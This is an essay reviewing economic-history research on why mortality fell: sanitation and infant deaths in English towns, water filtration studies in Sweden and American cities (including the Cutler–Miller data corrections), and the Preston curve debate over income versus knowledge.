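Infant deaths in the 16 large towns barely fell before about 1901. If cleaner towns were saving lives, babies should have been among the first to benefit, since diarrhea was one of their main killers. Cholera virtually disappeared from England after 1866, and dysentery was negligible by the 1870s. Typhoid fell sharply in the 1870s and early 1880s, then leveled off until about 1900. Deaths from diarrhea fell in the 1870s, mostly among adults and older children, but rose again in the 1890s.

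A possible explanation, suggested by Ewald's figures, is that towns had improved their water supplies but the germs that killed babies mostly reached them in other ways. Many towns replaced cesspits with regularly emptied pails, an improvement that still left excrement near homes. Flush toilets were not universal even in 1911. A run of hot summers in the 1890s set off large epidemics of diarrhea in all the big towns at once, whatever their usual level of mortality.

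Food was another route of infection. Arthur Newsholme, the medical officer of Brighton and later of the national Local Government Board, noticed that infant illness peaked at about six months of age, when many mothers moved their babies from breast to bottle. Bottle-fed babies were far more likely to fall ill. *Infant mortality and social causality* (Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter, 2024) describes how he first tried to teach mothers better hygiene, then concluded that families in crowded homes, with nowhere clean to keep milk, could not solve the problem themselves. Brighton began weekly rubbish collection in 1892 and made it twice weekly in 1899.

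The puzzle limits how much of the decline waterworks can explain. By 1875 diarrhea made up around 80 percent of the deaths that historians usually classify as waterborne. Clean water had nearly eliminated the most frightening of these diseases by then, but most of the deaths remained. The puzzle is less of a problem for the broader case for sanitation, because defenders can reply that towns had not yet finished their sanitary improvements.

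### Evidence from other countries

The estimated effects are smaller but more consistent in Swedish towns than in English ones. *Public water and sewerage investments and the urban mortality decline in Sweden* (Helgertz and Önnerfors, 2019) compared death rates before and after towns introduced water or sewer systems between 1875 and 1930. Deaths from waterborne disease fell by 9 percent, infant deaths by 6 percent and all deaths by 5 percent. Towns that built sewers first and added piped water later seem to have gained more from having both.

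Records from Stockholm allow a much closer look at the effect of water alone. The city began piping filtered water into homes in 1861, and about 26 percent of residents had it when cholera struck in 1866. *The effect of water filtration on cholera mortality* (Knutsson 2025) matched the water company's contracts to residential addresses and individual deaths in the parish registers, then compared monthly deaths at addresses with and without filtered water. During the outbreak, which killed 655 people by the official count, death rates were far lower at the addresses with filtered water. Knutsson concluded that filtration could remove almost all of the risk of dying from cholera.

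Filtered water worked against cholera in Stockholm without a large sewer system, which the city did not start building until the mid-1870s. This fits the English finding that clean water and sewers reinforce each other, because cholera depends on water far more than diarrhea does. But cholera was only a small part of Stockholm's mortality problem. The outbreak lasted four months and killed mostly adults, in a city where four in ten babies had been dying before their first birthday.

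The best-known evidence on sewers comes from Paris. According to Aidt and colleagues, Lionel Kesztenbaum and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal linked the spread of modern sewers across the city's neighborhoods between 1880 and 1914 to large gains in life expectancy. Knutsson points out that Paris already had pressurized water. The gains therefore came from adding sewers to a working water supply, and they should be smaller in a city without one.

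Results elsewhere vary widely. Aidt and colleagues list small or negligible effects on infant mortality in Bavaria, Switzerland and the larger Finnish cities, and bigger effects in Sydney, the smaller Finnish towns and a large sample of German towns. Surveying this research, Gallardo-Albarrán concludes that infant mortality fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent after towns provided clean water and sanitation.

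That range is the effect in a town that gets the services. The share of the whole decline due to them also depends on how many people gained the services and how far mortality fell.

The range may also shift as methods improve. Many of these studies compare towns that built at different dates. If the benefits of a waterworks grow as more houses connect, a town that built early is still improving when a later town opens its own, so the early town is a poor comparison. The estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. Gallardo-Albarrán notes that the studies he surveyed had not dealt with this problem.

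### Whether the towns were simply getting richer

Towns that could afford a waterworks could probably also afford better food and housing, so researchers may be attributing the effects of wealth to waterworks. Most of them look at changes within each town, which accounts for some towns having always been richer. But the results could still be misleading if the towns that built more were also getting richer faster.

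Chapman addressed this in three ways. He controlled for the value of taxable property per person, which had almost no relation to mortality. He checked deaths from childbirth and violence, which sewers should not affect but better medical care or rising wealth might, and found no link with town debt. He also compared each town with the surrounding countryside. Between 1871 and 1890, town debt was associated with fewer summer deaths from cholera, diarrhea and fever in the towns, but not in the rural parts of the same districts.

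These checks make it unlikely that a general improvement across a whole district explains his results. They do less to rule out a rise in wages within the town itself, because property values mainly reflect what landlords owned, and most of the deaths were in poor families.

Airborne disease provides another test, because better food should protect people from tuberculosis and pneumonia while sewers should do little. Helgertz and Önnerfors found that new water and sewer systems in Sweden had no effect on airborne deaths, which suggests that they were not just measuring the effects of wealth. Chapman's results are harder to interpret, because he found that investment explained 16 to 30 percent of the fall in airborne deaths. He suggests that town improvements reduced overcrowding, or that people who avoided typhoid were better able to survive other infections. But the same result would appear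 if town debt were partly a sign of prosperity. His estimates for particular diseases are also fragile, and the effect on waterborne deaths disappears when he uses a method that gives less weight to towns with extreme values.

Knutsson best answers the objection, because a city's incomes do not rise much in four months. He followed the same addresses over time, so he could check whether trends already differed at those with filtered water before the outbreak. Richer households might still have coped better with cholera. However, rich and poor often lived in the same buildings, and official advice on avoiding cholera did not mention drinking water. In an earlier Stockholm outbreak, excess mortality was two to three times the average among the upper classes and three to four times among the lower, a difference far too small to explain the near-total protection from filtered water.

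Income was not enough by itself in England either. Newsholme observed that miners were among the best-paid workers, yet unusually many of their babies died. But growth and sanitation can't be fully separated, because councils repaid their loans from taxes on property. Chapman holds the tax base constant, so he estimates what investment did for towns of a given wealth, but not how many of those towns could have paid for it had they stayed poor.

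## The dispute over clean water in American cities

Historians can usually find the year when a big American city began to filter or chlorinate its water, whereas they have to infer sanitary work in English towns from debts and accounts. They can therefore compare the American cities' death rates before and after the change. In the best-known study to do this, *The role of public health improvements in health advances*, Cutler and Miller (2005) looked at 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. They credited clean water with 43 percent of the fall in the overall death rate and 74 percent of the fall in infant deaths.

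Other economists relied on both figures. In a 2015 survey, Dora Costa cited the 74 percent figure and called filtration and chlorination perhaps the biggest contributor to the decline in infant mortality. But mistakes in the data produced most of the estimated effect on infant deaths, and the figure for all deaths depends on choices that look trivial.

### How Cutler and Miller reached 43 percent

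Filtration passes water through sand or other filters that trap bacteria, and chlorination disinfects it with chlorine. Jersey City began chlorinating its water in 1908, and most big cities did the same within a decade. Filtration plants were expensive and spread more slowly. Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Cincinnati began building theirs around 1900, while Chicago and Milwaukee waited decades.

Cutler and Miller used these differences in timing to estimate how much filtration reduced deaths. Suppose two cities each have 20 deaths per 1,000 people, and only one starts filtering its water. A few years later its death rate is 16, and the other city's is 18. Without filtration the first city would presumably also have reached 18, so filtration cut its deaths by about 11 percent. Cutler and Miller made this comparison across all their cities at once, adjusting for each city's population mix, its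 long-run trend and its death rates in the previous five years.

The method fails if cities started filtering when something else was about to change their death rates. Cutler and Miller (2004) argued in the working-paper version that politics made the exact year a city started filtering close to arbitrary. Philadelphia's council, for example, approved an experimental plant in 1892, during a cholera outbreak in Europe, and dropped it when the outbreak passed. A rival scheme collapsed in 1898, when a councilman revealed that he had been offered bribes to support it, and the city then had to wait for a new mayor.

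Filtration lowered the overall death rate by an estimated 0.16 log points, and chlorination had almost no estimated effect. The combined effect was -0.13 log points, which Cutler and Miller interpreted as a 13 percent reduction. The death rate had fallen by 30 percent, so this reduction would account for 43 percent of the decline.

That calculation mixed log points with percentages. A change of -0.13 log points is a fall of 12 percent, so the share should have been 41 percent. Cutler and Miller acknowledged this in *Erratum* after the economic historian Claudia Goldin spotted the error. With both numbers in logs, the share is 36 percent. For infants, the same correction cut the share from 74 percent to 59 percent, or to 47 percent in logs.

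In the corrected figures, waterborne diseases accounted for only about 5 percent of the total decline in mortality. Another 20 percent came from the effect of clean water on pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria, none of which spreads mainly through water. Cutler and Miller could not trace 12 of their 41 percentage points to any particular disease.

Cutler and Miller had a possible explanation. More than a century ago, Hiram Mills in Massachusetts and J. J. Reincke in Hamburg each noticed that deaths from many causes fell after a city filtered its water, perhaps because people who avoided waterborne illness could better resist other infections. Clean water did not reduce deaths from cancer or diabetes, which fits this account. However, death rates were already about 9 percent lower in the five years before filtration began. Cutler and Miller suggested this was because some plants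 had opened in stages, but deaths may also have been falling for other reasons.

### A second study with 25 cities

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*. Besides filtration and chlorination, they tested sewage treatment, aqueducts and similar projects that brought in cleaner water, limits on bacteria in milk, and rules that milk come from cows tested for tuberculosis. They found that filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent, but found no sign that any of the other measures contributed to the decline.

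An 11 or 12 percent reduction is a real benefit, but infant deaths in these cities fell by 79 percent, from 383 per 100,000 residents to 80 by 1940. In a 2019 version of the paper, Anderson, Charles and Rees estimated that the 1940 figure would have been 97 if no city had built a filtration plant. Filtration therefore accounts for 17 of the 303 fewer deaths per 100,000, or about 6 percent of the decline. Even at the upper end of their margin of error, the share is about 10 percent. They estimated that filtration reduced deaths at all ages by 1 to 2 percent, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

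The timing of infant deaths helps explain why filtration did so little. Diarrhea killed many more small children in summer than in the rest of the year. In related work summarized by NBER, filtration reduced diarrhea deaths among small children by 15 percent in the cooler months but had no clear effect between June and September. Contaminated food and contact between people probably caused most of the summer deaths, as they seem to have done in English towns.

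The study's evidence on the other measures is weaker. Its estimates for milk rules were imprecise, and many cities enforced those rules poorly. Every major American city had sewers by the early 1900s, so the study could test only whether treating sewage before discharging it saved lives, not whether building the sewers had.

### Why the estimates differ

Both teams found that filtration cut typhoid deaths by 36 or 37 percent. To find out why the teams disagreed about other deaths, Anderson and colleagues started with Cutler and Miller's data and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the estimated effect of filtration, in log points, after each change.

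| Change, added to those above it | All deaths | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| Remove false zeros for Memphis | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Correct infant death counts | – | −0.13 |
| Use one method to estimate population | −0.08 | – |
| Use Anderson and colleagues' dates | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Use their statistical model | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Use their 25 cities, 1900–1940 | −0.02 | about −0.12 |

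Nobody disputes the transcription errors. Memphis did not report its deaths for 1916, and Cutler and Miller's spreadsheet treated the gap as a death rate of zero when it calculated the city's past mortality for each of the next five years. They also entered 79 of 410 infant death counts incorrectly. For Pittsburgh in 1901, they seem to have copied the number of deaths at all ages, 6,578, instead of the 1,580 infant deaths.

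A more systematic mistake affected nine cities between 1910 and 1917. Cutler and Miller had separate figures for white and nonwhite residents and meant to average the two death rates, weighting each by the group's share of the population. Instead, they applied the weights to the number of deaths. If a city is half white and half Black and 500 infants die in each group, this gives 250 plus 250, or 500 deaths instead of 1,000. The counts for Memphis and New Orleans were about half the correct number. Because cities were adopting filtration during these years, a false dip in infant deaths could easily look like a benefit of filtration.

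In *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”*, Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted the corrections, which reduced their infant estimate from -0.43 to -0.13. They did not give a new estimate of clean water's share of the fall in infant deaths. Repeating their original calculation with the corrected coefficients for filtration and chlorination gives a combined reduction of about 4 percent, or roughly 6 percent of the fall. Filtration alone would account for about 20 percent of the fall, and both shares are far below the original 74 percent.

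They also argued that a smaller effect on infants was unsurprising, because many infant deaths came soon after birth and breastfed babies drank little water. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) replied in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* that most mothers in Chicago did not breastfeed exclusively, and that babies often ate gruel made with water and cow's milk. Anderson and his coauthors were right that the change mattered, since other researchers had built on the larger figure.

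Anderson and colleagues dated filtration in Philadelphia to 1906, while Cutler and Miller originally used 1908 and now prefer 1909. The city opened filtration plants in 1902, 1905 and 1906, but the plant that supplied most of its water was not finished until 1909. Using Anderson and colleagues' dates for all the cities shrinks Cutler and Miller's corrected estimate for all deaths from -0.13 to -0.09.

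Much of that difference comes from how each team treated a plant's first year. If a plant opened in September, Anderson and colleagues might count a third of that year as filtered, while Cutler and Miller counted all of it. When Cutler and Miller kept the other team's dates but counted whole years, the estimated effect grew from -0.09 to -0.15. Counting part years is better in principle, but researchers can't tell from a plant's opening month how many homes it supplied. An estimate this sensitive to a few months' difference probably depends heavily on a small number of cities and years.

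Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates and found that every result lay within the margin of error of their corrected estimate. This offers limited reassurance because the margin is very wide, from about -0.25 to -0.02. Within that range, filtration's share of the decline could be anywhere from under 10 percent to over 70 percent.

A death rate is deaths divided by population, but city populations were counted only in censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau published at the time. The Bureau had calculated them by assuming that each city was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. For later years, Cutler and Miller estimated population by drawing a straight line between censuses. Anderson and colleagues used the straight-line method for all years, which shrank the estimate from -0.13 to -0.08.

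Detroit shows how the published rates can be wrong. The city grew very quickly as the car industry expanded, but the bureau's figures imply a population of only a little over 600,000 in 1917, while interpolating between the censuses gives more than 800,000. Cutler and Miller's death rate for 1917 is therefore too high, at 1,894 per 100,000. It drops to 1,451 in 1918, when they switched methods, so their data show mortality falling by almost a quarter in the year of the influenza pandemic.

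Cutler and Miller replied that interpolation discards information from the Census Bureau and that neither method captures sudden changes caused by war or influenza. Both points are true, but Anderson and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the bureau made its projections without knowing the results of the 1920 census, which interpolation uses.

### What remains of the 43 percent

In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality: Comment*, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected only the mistakes they considered unambiguous. They then put clean water's share of the total mortality decline at 38 percent, which they described as close to their original result. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) focused on the population figures in the final rejoinder, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality: Reply*.

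The 38 percent estimate is hard to defend because it relies on the published death rates. When the rates are recalculated with interpolated populations, filtration accounts for about a quarter of the decline using Cutler and Miller's dates and about 14 percent using the other team's. The estimate also depends on whether the model includes a separate long-run trend for each city. In 2018, Cutler, Maryaline Catillon and Thomas Getzen analyzed the same 13 cities without those trends and found that filtration reduced deaths by only about 4 percent.

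Anderson and colleagues suggest that rising incomes, better living conditions and better nutrition may explain the part of the mortality decline that filtration does not. They acknowledge that nobody has found a good natural experiment to test this. Without one, attributing the rest of the decline to nutrition would repeat McKeown's argument by elimination.

### Who benefited from chlorine

City averages can also hide benefits to particular groups. Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *Water purification efforts and the black‐white infant mortality gap, 1906–1938*, found that chlorination reduced deaths among Black infants by 9 percent and narrowed the gap between Black and white infants by 10 percent, but had no detectable effect on deaths among white infants. Filtration helped both groups.

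Black families may have had less money for fuel and less time to boil their water, so chlorine may have protected children who had no other protection. Black children were also more likely to be malnourished, which would have made waterborne infections more dangerous. Chlorination reduced diarrhea deaths among Black children under two by 17 percent, which supports the view that cleaner water was the reason. In a city with a small Black population, even a benefit of this size would barely change the overall death rate.

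### Boston's suburbs and Chicago

Much of the sanitary work in American cities came before 1900, when both of the multi-city studies begin. *Watersheds in Child Mortality* (Alsan and Goldin 2015) examines towns around Boston between 1880 and 1920. Massachusetts law forced towns whose sewage drained toward Boston Harbor to join a regional sewer system. Engineers decided the order of construction largely by terrain and distance from the outlets, and quicksand and boulders caused delays. Towns could choose whether to take water from a regional supply but had little control over when it arrived. The timing was therefore less likely to reflect a town's health or wealth. Alsan and Goldin left out Boston itself because it had started the projects.

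Clean water and sewers each did little alone, but together they lowered mortality among children under five by 26.6 log points, about a third of the total fall of 79.2. They also accounted for 22.8 log points of the 47.7-point fall in infant mortality, or nearly half. If the declines were measured in percentages instead of log points, the share for children under five would be about 43 percent.

Child mortality fell by 79 log points in the 15 towns that got both services and by 53 in towns that got neither. This simpler comparison gives a difference of 26 log points, which matches the estimated effect. But child mortality still fell two-thirds as much in the towns with neither service, so something else was also saving many children. Other sanitation measures may have been part of the reason, since from 1886 the state protected inland waters and sent engineers to advise towns.

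The decline was mainly in deaths from gut diseases, and Alsan and Goldin found no effect on tuberculosis or on deaths among older children and adults. This makes their result easier to believe than Cutler and Miller's, but it does not support the idea that clean water greatly reduces other infections.

Evidence for that idea comes mainly from Chicago, which drew its drinking water from Lake Michigan and emptied its sewage into the same lake. In *Death and the City* (2005), Ferrie and Troesken credited cleaner water with 30 to 50 percent of the 60 percent fall in the city's death rate between 1850 and 1925. In the version they published in 2008, the range was 35 to 56 percent. These estimates include declines in deaths from pneumonia, tuberculosis and other diseases not usually linked to water.

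Chicago's death rate began to fall sharply around 1893, when the city finished a water intake four miles from shore and closed the old ones near the sewage. It fell sharply again in 1917, when the city finished extending chlorination to its whole supply. Ferrie and Troesken doubted that milk inspection explained the first fall, because inspectors tested milk for fat, not bacteria. They also judged that the diphtheria antitoxin the health department began distributing in 1895 had a much smaller effect than cleaner water.

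It is hard to know from one city how far deaths would have fallen anyway, and infant and child mortality in Chicago was already falling before 1893. Still, the finding is compatible with the small effects Anderson and colleagues measured after 1900. Chicago did not filter its water until 1947, and Ferrie and Troesken believed its most important water improvements came before 1900. Moving an intake away from raw sewage may have saved many more lives than filtering water that was already fairly clean.

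### The data that would settle it

Better records from before 1900 would help most, because they would show whether the largest gains came before the period both teams analyzed. By 2021 Anderson and colleagues had collected death records for 14 cities for 1880 to 1899 from the National Library of Medicine, and they planned to study sewer construction and the spread of manufactured ice.

Researchers also need reliable population figures for each year. Cutler and Miller propose starting from a census, adding births and arrivals, and subtracting deaths and departures. Most of the birth and death counts exist, but Cutler and Miller know of no annual records of people moving into and out of each city, so researchers would have to estimate migration.

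The dates when water plants opened are a poor substitute for records of who drank the water. The ideal data would give the share of residents with clean water each month, with more weight on those most likely to die of waterborne disease. Waterworks maps and connection records, matched to the addresses on death certificates, could approximate this. A study that did so in several American cities, with deaths separated by age, race, cause and month, could test whether clean water reduced deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis. The largest and smallest estimates of clean water's effect differ most on these two diseases.

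## The case for knowledge that spreads between countries

In a 1975 paper, the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against national income per person at several dates. At each date, people in richer countries lived longer, and the same difference in income went with a much larger difference in life expectancy among poor countries than among rich ones. Economists now call this relation at a single date the Preston curve.

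Preston's main finding was that the curve had moved upward. People in the 1960s lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. Cutler and colleagues give a later example. In 2000, China was about as rich as the United States had been in the 1880s, but its life expectancy was about 72 years, close to the American figure for 1970.

### Splitting the gain in two

Preston treated life expectancy as a function of income and date. Economic growth moves a country along the curve, while anything else that lengthens lives raises the curve itself:

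gain in life expectancy = gain from moving along the old curve + rise of the curve at the new income

Suppose a country's income doubles from $500 to $1,000 per person between the 1930s and the 1960s, and its life expectancy rises from 40 to 60. In the 1930s, countries with $1,000 per person had a life expectancy of 45. Growth alone would therefore have added 5 years. The other 15 years come from the rise in life expectancy at a given level of income, so causes other than income account for 75 percent of the gain.

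The split changes a little if we count the rise of the curve before the rise in income. If countries with an income of $500 had a life expectancy of 54 in the 1960s, the rise of the curve adds 14 years and income adds 6. The same problem arose with food and clean water.

Preston estimated that world life expectancy rose by 12.2 years between 1938 and 1963, and that the upward shift of the curve relating life expectancy to income accounted for 9.7 of them, or about 80 percent. He put the share due to causes other than income at 75 to 90 percent. Any such estimate is uncertain because income figures for the 1930s are poor. But Cutler and colleagues point out that by 1960 many countries had a higher life expectancy than any income recorded in 1930 would have predicted.

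Literacy and food supplies had also improved, and the 1975 calculation counted any benefit from them that did not come through income as part of the rise of the curve. In *Causes and Consequences of Mortality Declines in Less Developed Countries*, Preston (1980) tried to separate out these benefits. He used data from 36 countries around 1940 to estimate how life expectancy depended on income, literacy and calories, then applied the formula to 1970 figures for 94 poor countries. People in those countries were living almost nine years longer than the formula predicted. Their life expectancy had risen by 17.6 years since the late 1930s, so the rise of the curve accounted for about half of the gain.

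The curve rose by about nine years in both studies. The share fell from 80 percent mainly because the total gain was larger in the later study. That total is uncertain, since its starting figure of 32 years rested on very little data.

Preston's second method, which looked at changes within the countries that had data for both dates, gave an even higher share. In the 17 poor ones, changes in income, literacy and calories could not explain 16.5 of the 20.1 years gained, or about 80 percent. He trusted this result less because errors in the data distort changes over time more than they distort levels, and they make income and literacy look less important than they are.

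### What raised the curve

Some of the rise in life expectancy came from what people did at home. Once families knew that germs caused disease, they could protect babies cheaply by washing their hands, boiling milk and bottles, and keeping flies off food. Without that knowledge, even a well-funded institution could waste its efforts. *The 20th Century Transformation of Human Health* (Jamison, Jha and colleagues, 2011) mentions that the British-led army in India had instructions to march at right angles to the wind during cholera outbreaks. The National Research Council's *Mortality* (2000) attributes the faster gains in industrial countries after about 1900 largely to new medical knowledge and its spread to the public.

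Governments in poor countries also vaccinated children, distributed cheap drugs and sprayed insecticide against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Preston cites an estimate by Peter Newman that Sri Lanka's antimalaria campaign, which began in 1946, accounted for 42 percent of the fall in the country's death rate over the following years. Such programs cost roughly 10 to 30 cents per person per year. For poor countries as a whole, Preston could only narrow malaria's share of the decline in mortality from 1900 to 1970 to between 13 and 33 percent.

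These campaigns needed trained staff and a working public administration, but little foreign money. Preston estimated that outside aid made up less than 3 percent of health spending in poor countries. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity central to malaria control, spent only $5 million on it between 1914 and 1954, not counting salaries and overhead. Rich countries contributed mainly by developing cheap methods, showing that they worked and training people to use them.

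Cheap public health measures do not explain the whole decline. Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis accounted for perhaps a third of it, and Preston doubted that vaccines or antibiotics had done much against them in poor countries. Diarrhea accounted for about another 9 percent, and the main remedy was water pipes and sewers, which cost far more than spraying. He thought better living standards had probably lowered mortality mostly by reducing deaths from these diseases. This is roughly consistent with his estimate that the rise of the curve explained half the gain.

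### Why the curve cannot separate discovery from diffusion

The curve rises through discovery, meaning a new treatment, vaccine, tool or piece of medical knowledge. It also rises through diffusion, the spread of an existing tool or practice to the people who could benefit from it. Suppose scientists invent a vaccine in 1935, and by 1965 it has reached half of a country's children and added two years to life expectancy. There would have been no gain without both the invention and the delivery. Preston's method can measure the two-year gain but cannot divide it between discovery and diffusion.

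Much of what reached poor countries after the Second World War was already familiar in rich ones. Cutler and colleagues describe 200 years' worth of progress arriving in a very short time. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Disease and Development* likewise attributes most of the decline in mortality in poorer countries after 1940 to the fast spread of new technologies and practices. But many of the tools were recent. Preston notes that, apart from smallpox vaccination and improvements to water and sewers, nearly all the methods that poor countries used widely were products of the twentieth century. Even a well-run health ministry could not have distributed penicillin in 1935, because it was not yet available as a drug.

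Differences between countries suggest how much diffusion matters. Once a drug exists, every country could in principle use it, so if the curve rises further in one region than another, the likely reason is that more people there are getting the drug. Preston estimated the rise at 9.5 years for Latin America and 7.2 for Africa, where public health programs had reached fewer people and scattered populations made them expensive. But malaria was also unusually hard to control in Africa, so differences in delivery don't explain the whole gap. *International medical technology diffusion* (2007) found that medical advances made elsewhere contributed substantially to life expectancy in 63 countries that relied on imported technology. This shows that foreign discoveries spread, but it doesn't separate the value of a discovery from the value of getting it to patients.

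### The case that wealth causes health

*Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) made the best-known modern argument that higher incomes lower mortality. In 1990 infant mortality averaged 114 per 1,000 births in the poorest quarter of countries, 66 in the next quarter, 34 in the third and 9 in the richest. Higher incomes could explain these differences, since families and governments spend them on food, clean water and shelter. But healthy workers may also earn more, or good government may produce both wealth and health.

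Pritchett and Summers studied changes within 58 developing countries over five-year periods from 1960 to 1985, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as climate. They then isolated the part of income growth related to outside factors, such as a country's export and import prices. A collapse in the world price of coffee, for example, lowers incomes in a country that exports it but does not directly make babies ill. If infant mortality then falls more slowly there than elsewhere, lower income is the probable reason.

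In "Wealthier Is Healthier" (1996), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers concluded that a 10 percent rise in income lowers infant mortality by 2 to 4 percent in the long run. Growth in many poor countries slowed sharply in the 1980s. Pritchett and Summers estimated that if it had continued at its earlier pace, about 660,000 to 1.3 million fewer children under five would have died in 1990 alone, even leaving out India and China.

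The causal evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Pritchett and Summers trusted trade prices most as an outside factor, but the estimate based on them was too imprecise to rule out no effect. One of their three other factors, the gap between official and black-market exchange rates, failed their tests, perhaps because it widens during civil unrest, which harms health directly. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in income added only about a month to life expectancy, and they could not rule out zero.

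Their results also conflict with Preston's less than the title of their paper implies. In their sample, income grew by an average of 71 percent between 1960 and 1990, and infant mortality fell by an average of 50 percent. By their estimates, that much growth would lower infant mortality by 10 to 19 percent. Measured in log points, this is roughly 15 to 31 percent of the fall, close to the 10 to 25 percent that Preston attributed to income. But they also found that differences in income growth explained about 40 percent of the differences between countries in how much mortality improved. Income may help explain why infant mortality fell faster in South Korea than in Ghana, but explain much less of the decline that both countries shared.

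A more recent argument for income concerns American adults. Huetsch, Krueger and Ludwig (2026), in *The Medical Expansion, Life Expectancy, and Endogenous Directed Technical Change*, built an economic model in which people divide their health spending between modern medicine and more basic goods. They credit modern medicine with almost a quarter of the gain in adult life expectancy between 1940 and 2020. La Fonte's summary of the work, *How growth shaped the medical expansion*, attributes most of the gain to income growth and the basic health spending that came with it. But some basic spending improves health only because people have learned what to buy, so the gains attributed to income in a model like this may include some that Preston would have credited to knowledge.

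### Replies to the case for income

The economist Richard Easterlin noted that countries began modern economic growth at widely different dates, but their mortality declines began much closer together, mostly after 1870. If growth were the main cause, the mortality declines should be equally spread out. New knowledge about disease, shared between countries, would explain the clustering better, although this argument depends on treating England's earlier gains as a temporary recovery.

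Cutler and colleagues found almost no relationship between economic growth and changes in life expectancy over periods of 10, 20 or 40 years between 1960 and 2000. China made nearly all of its postwar progress against infant mortality before its economy took off around 1980. In India, infant mortality fell more slowly after the reforms of the early 1990s, even though growth sped up. Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares found that until the 1990s countries converged much more on income and length of life combined than on income alone, because survival in poor countries was catching up faster than earnings.

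Income could still affect health even if the data show no correlation between them. When fewer children die, the population grows, and the same land and capital must support more people. Acemoglu and Johnson argued that health improvements can lower income per person in this way, at least for a time. Growth could then be improving health while better health held down income, and the two effects would offset each other in the data. The choice of health measure also matters, since Pritchett and Summers found their clearest results for infant mortality and only weak ones for life expectancy.

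In a 2006 synthesis, Cutler and colleagues proposed that scientific advance and its application are the ultimate source of better health, and they played down direct effects of income. They allow that food and economic growth may have mattered a good deal before the mid-nineteenth century, but give the larger role after that to public health and, from the 1930s, to medicine. In their account, income and schooling matter largely because they help societies produce knowledge and people use it. They also suggest that one reason educated people live longer than others in the same country is that they tend to take up new knowledge first.

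This account fits more of the evidence than one based on income alone, partly because "knowledge" covers so much. Sewers, soap and heart drugs all count as applied science. The synthesis therefore provides little evidence about how much of the decline would have happened if the knowledge had existed but nobody had paid to use it.

### Poor countries with long lives

Several poor countries achieved low mortality well before they became rich. Preston calculated that if the 1940 relationship between income and life expectancy had still held in the early 1970s, life expectancy would have been 46.9 years in Sri Lanka and 56.1 in Costa Rica. The actual figures were 67.8 and 68.2. The table compares economic growth with the fall in infant mortality between 1960 and 1990, using figures from Pritchett and Summers.

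| Country | Change in income per person | Fall in infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +500% | 80% |
| China | +240% | 78% |
| Brazil | +190% | 50% |
| Pakistan | +97% | 36% |
| Sri Lanka | +51% | 72% |
| Jamaica | +39% | 74% |
| Ghana | −14% | 35% |

Jamaica nearly matched South Korea's decline in mortality with less than a tenth of the economic growth, and infant mortality in Ghana fell by a third while people were getting poorer.

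The demographer John Caldwell studied Sri Lanka, Costa Rica and the Indian state of Kerala, and stressed the position of women. Mothers usually look after sick children, and those with more schooling are better placed to act on medical advice. For example, they are more likely to make good use of oral rehydration, a cheap mixture of salts, sugar and water that keeps children with diarrhea from dying of dehydration. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen put more weight on effective public programs. China relied on such programs too, but its government sometimes forced whole villages to take part in campaigns against mosquitoes and other threats to health. China's record on mortality was also far from steady, since the same government presided over the famine of 1958–61.

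These places had very different political systems, but they all had basic schooling that reached girls as well as boys, and simple health services that reached people outside the big cities. That is a plausible explanation for their success, but scholars chose these cases because they had succeeded. A fair test would also include countries that built schools and clinics and benefited less. Preston thought it unfortunate that Sri Lanka had attracted so much attention, since the rise there was larger than in any other poor country he studied.

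It is also hard to tell how much schooling contributed. In Preston's comparison across countries, a literacy rate 10 percentage points higher went with about two more years of life expectancy. In *Education and Health*, Lutz and Kebede (2018) redrew the Preston curve with education in place of income and argued that education matters more. If they are right, the curve rose partly because people were better educated than those in equally rich countries a generation earlier. But schooling can't be the whole explanation, because Preston's prediction for Sri Lanka accounted for its literacy and was still 21 years too low.

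### The American curve since 2010

In *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal*, Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) drew Preston curves for American states from 1980 to 2019 and for counties from 2000 to 2019. Until 2010, much as in Preston's own curves, places grew richer and people also lived longer at any given income. Between 2010 and 2019 real incomes kept rising, but life expectancy stagnated or fell. The curves also became steeper, because poorer places did worst.

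The pattern holds when Khanna and colleagues use incomes from before the 2008 recession, adjust for local prices, or replace income with the share of college graduates. It appears among men and women and among Black and white Americans. The reversal was most pronounced among young and middle-aged adults and did not appear among people over 75, whose death rates kept improving in the usual way.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated what life expectancy would have been in 2019 if its relationship with various county characteristics had stayed the same as in 2010. The estimates based on income, education, wealth or health insurance were higher than actual life expectancy, while those based on poverty, inequality or marriage rates were lower. They suggest that social breakdown may have offset some of the benefits of growth. This is a hypothesis, because the comparisons take one characteristic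 at a time and can't establish causes.

The curve stalled even though American doctors knew no less in 2019 than in 2010, because its height also reflects drug overdoses, suicide and anything else that affects survival at a given income. The same caution applies to Preston's original result, since the rise he measured was the combined effect of everything except income. New knowledge may have saved more lives than that rise suggests if other changes, such as the spread of smoking, were increasing deaths at the same time.

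The gap has widened in Sweden as well as the United States. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* compares income groups rather than places, and finds that the Swedish curve has risen most among the rich, particularly for men. Khanna and colleagues also raise the possibility that the period before 2010 was the unusual one, because better treatment of heart disease may have raised life expectancy faster than its long-run trend. Their data end in 2019. The American death rate has since fallen to a provisional record low, in 2025, so a curve for the 2020s might show the rise resuming.

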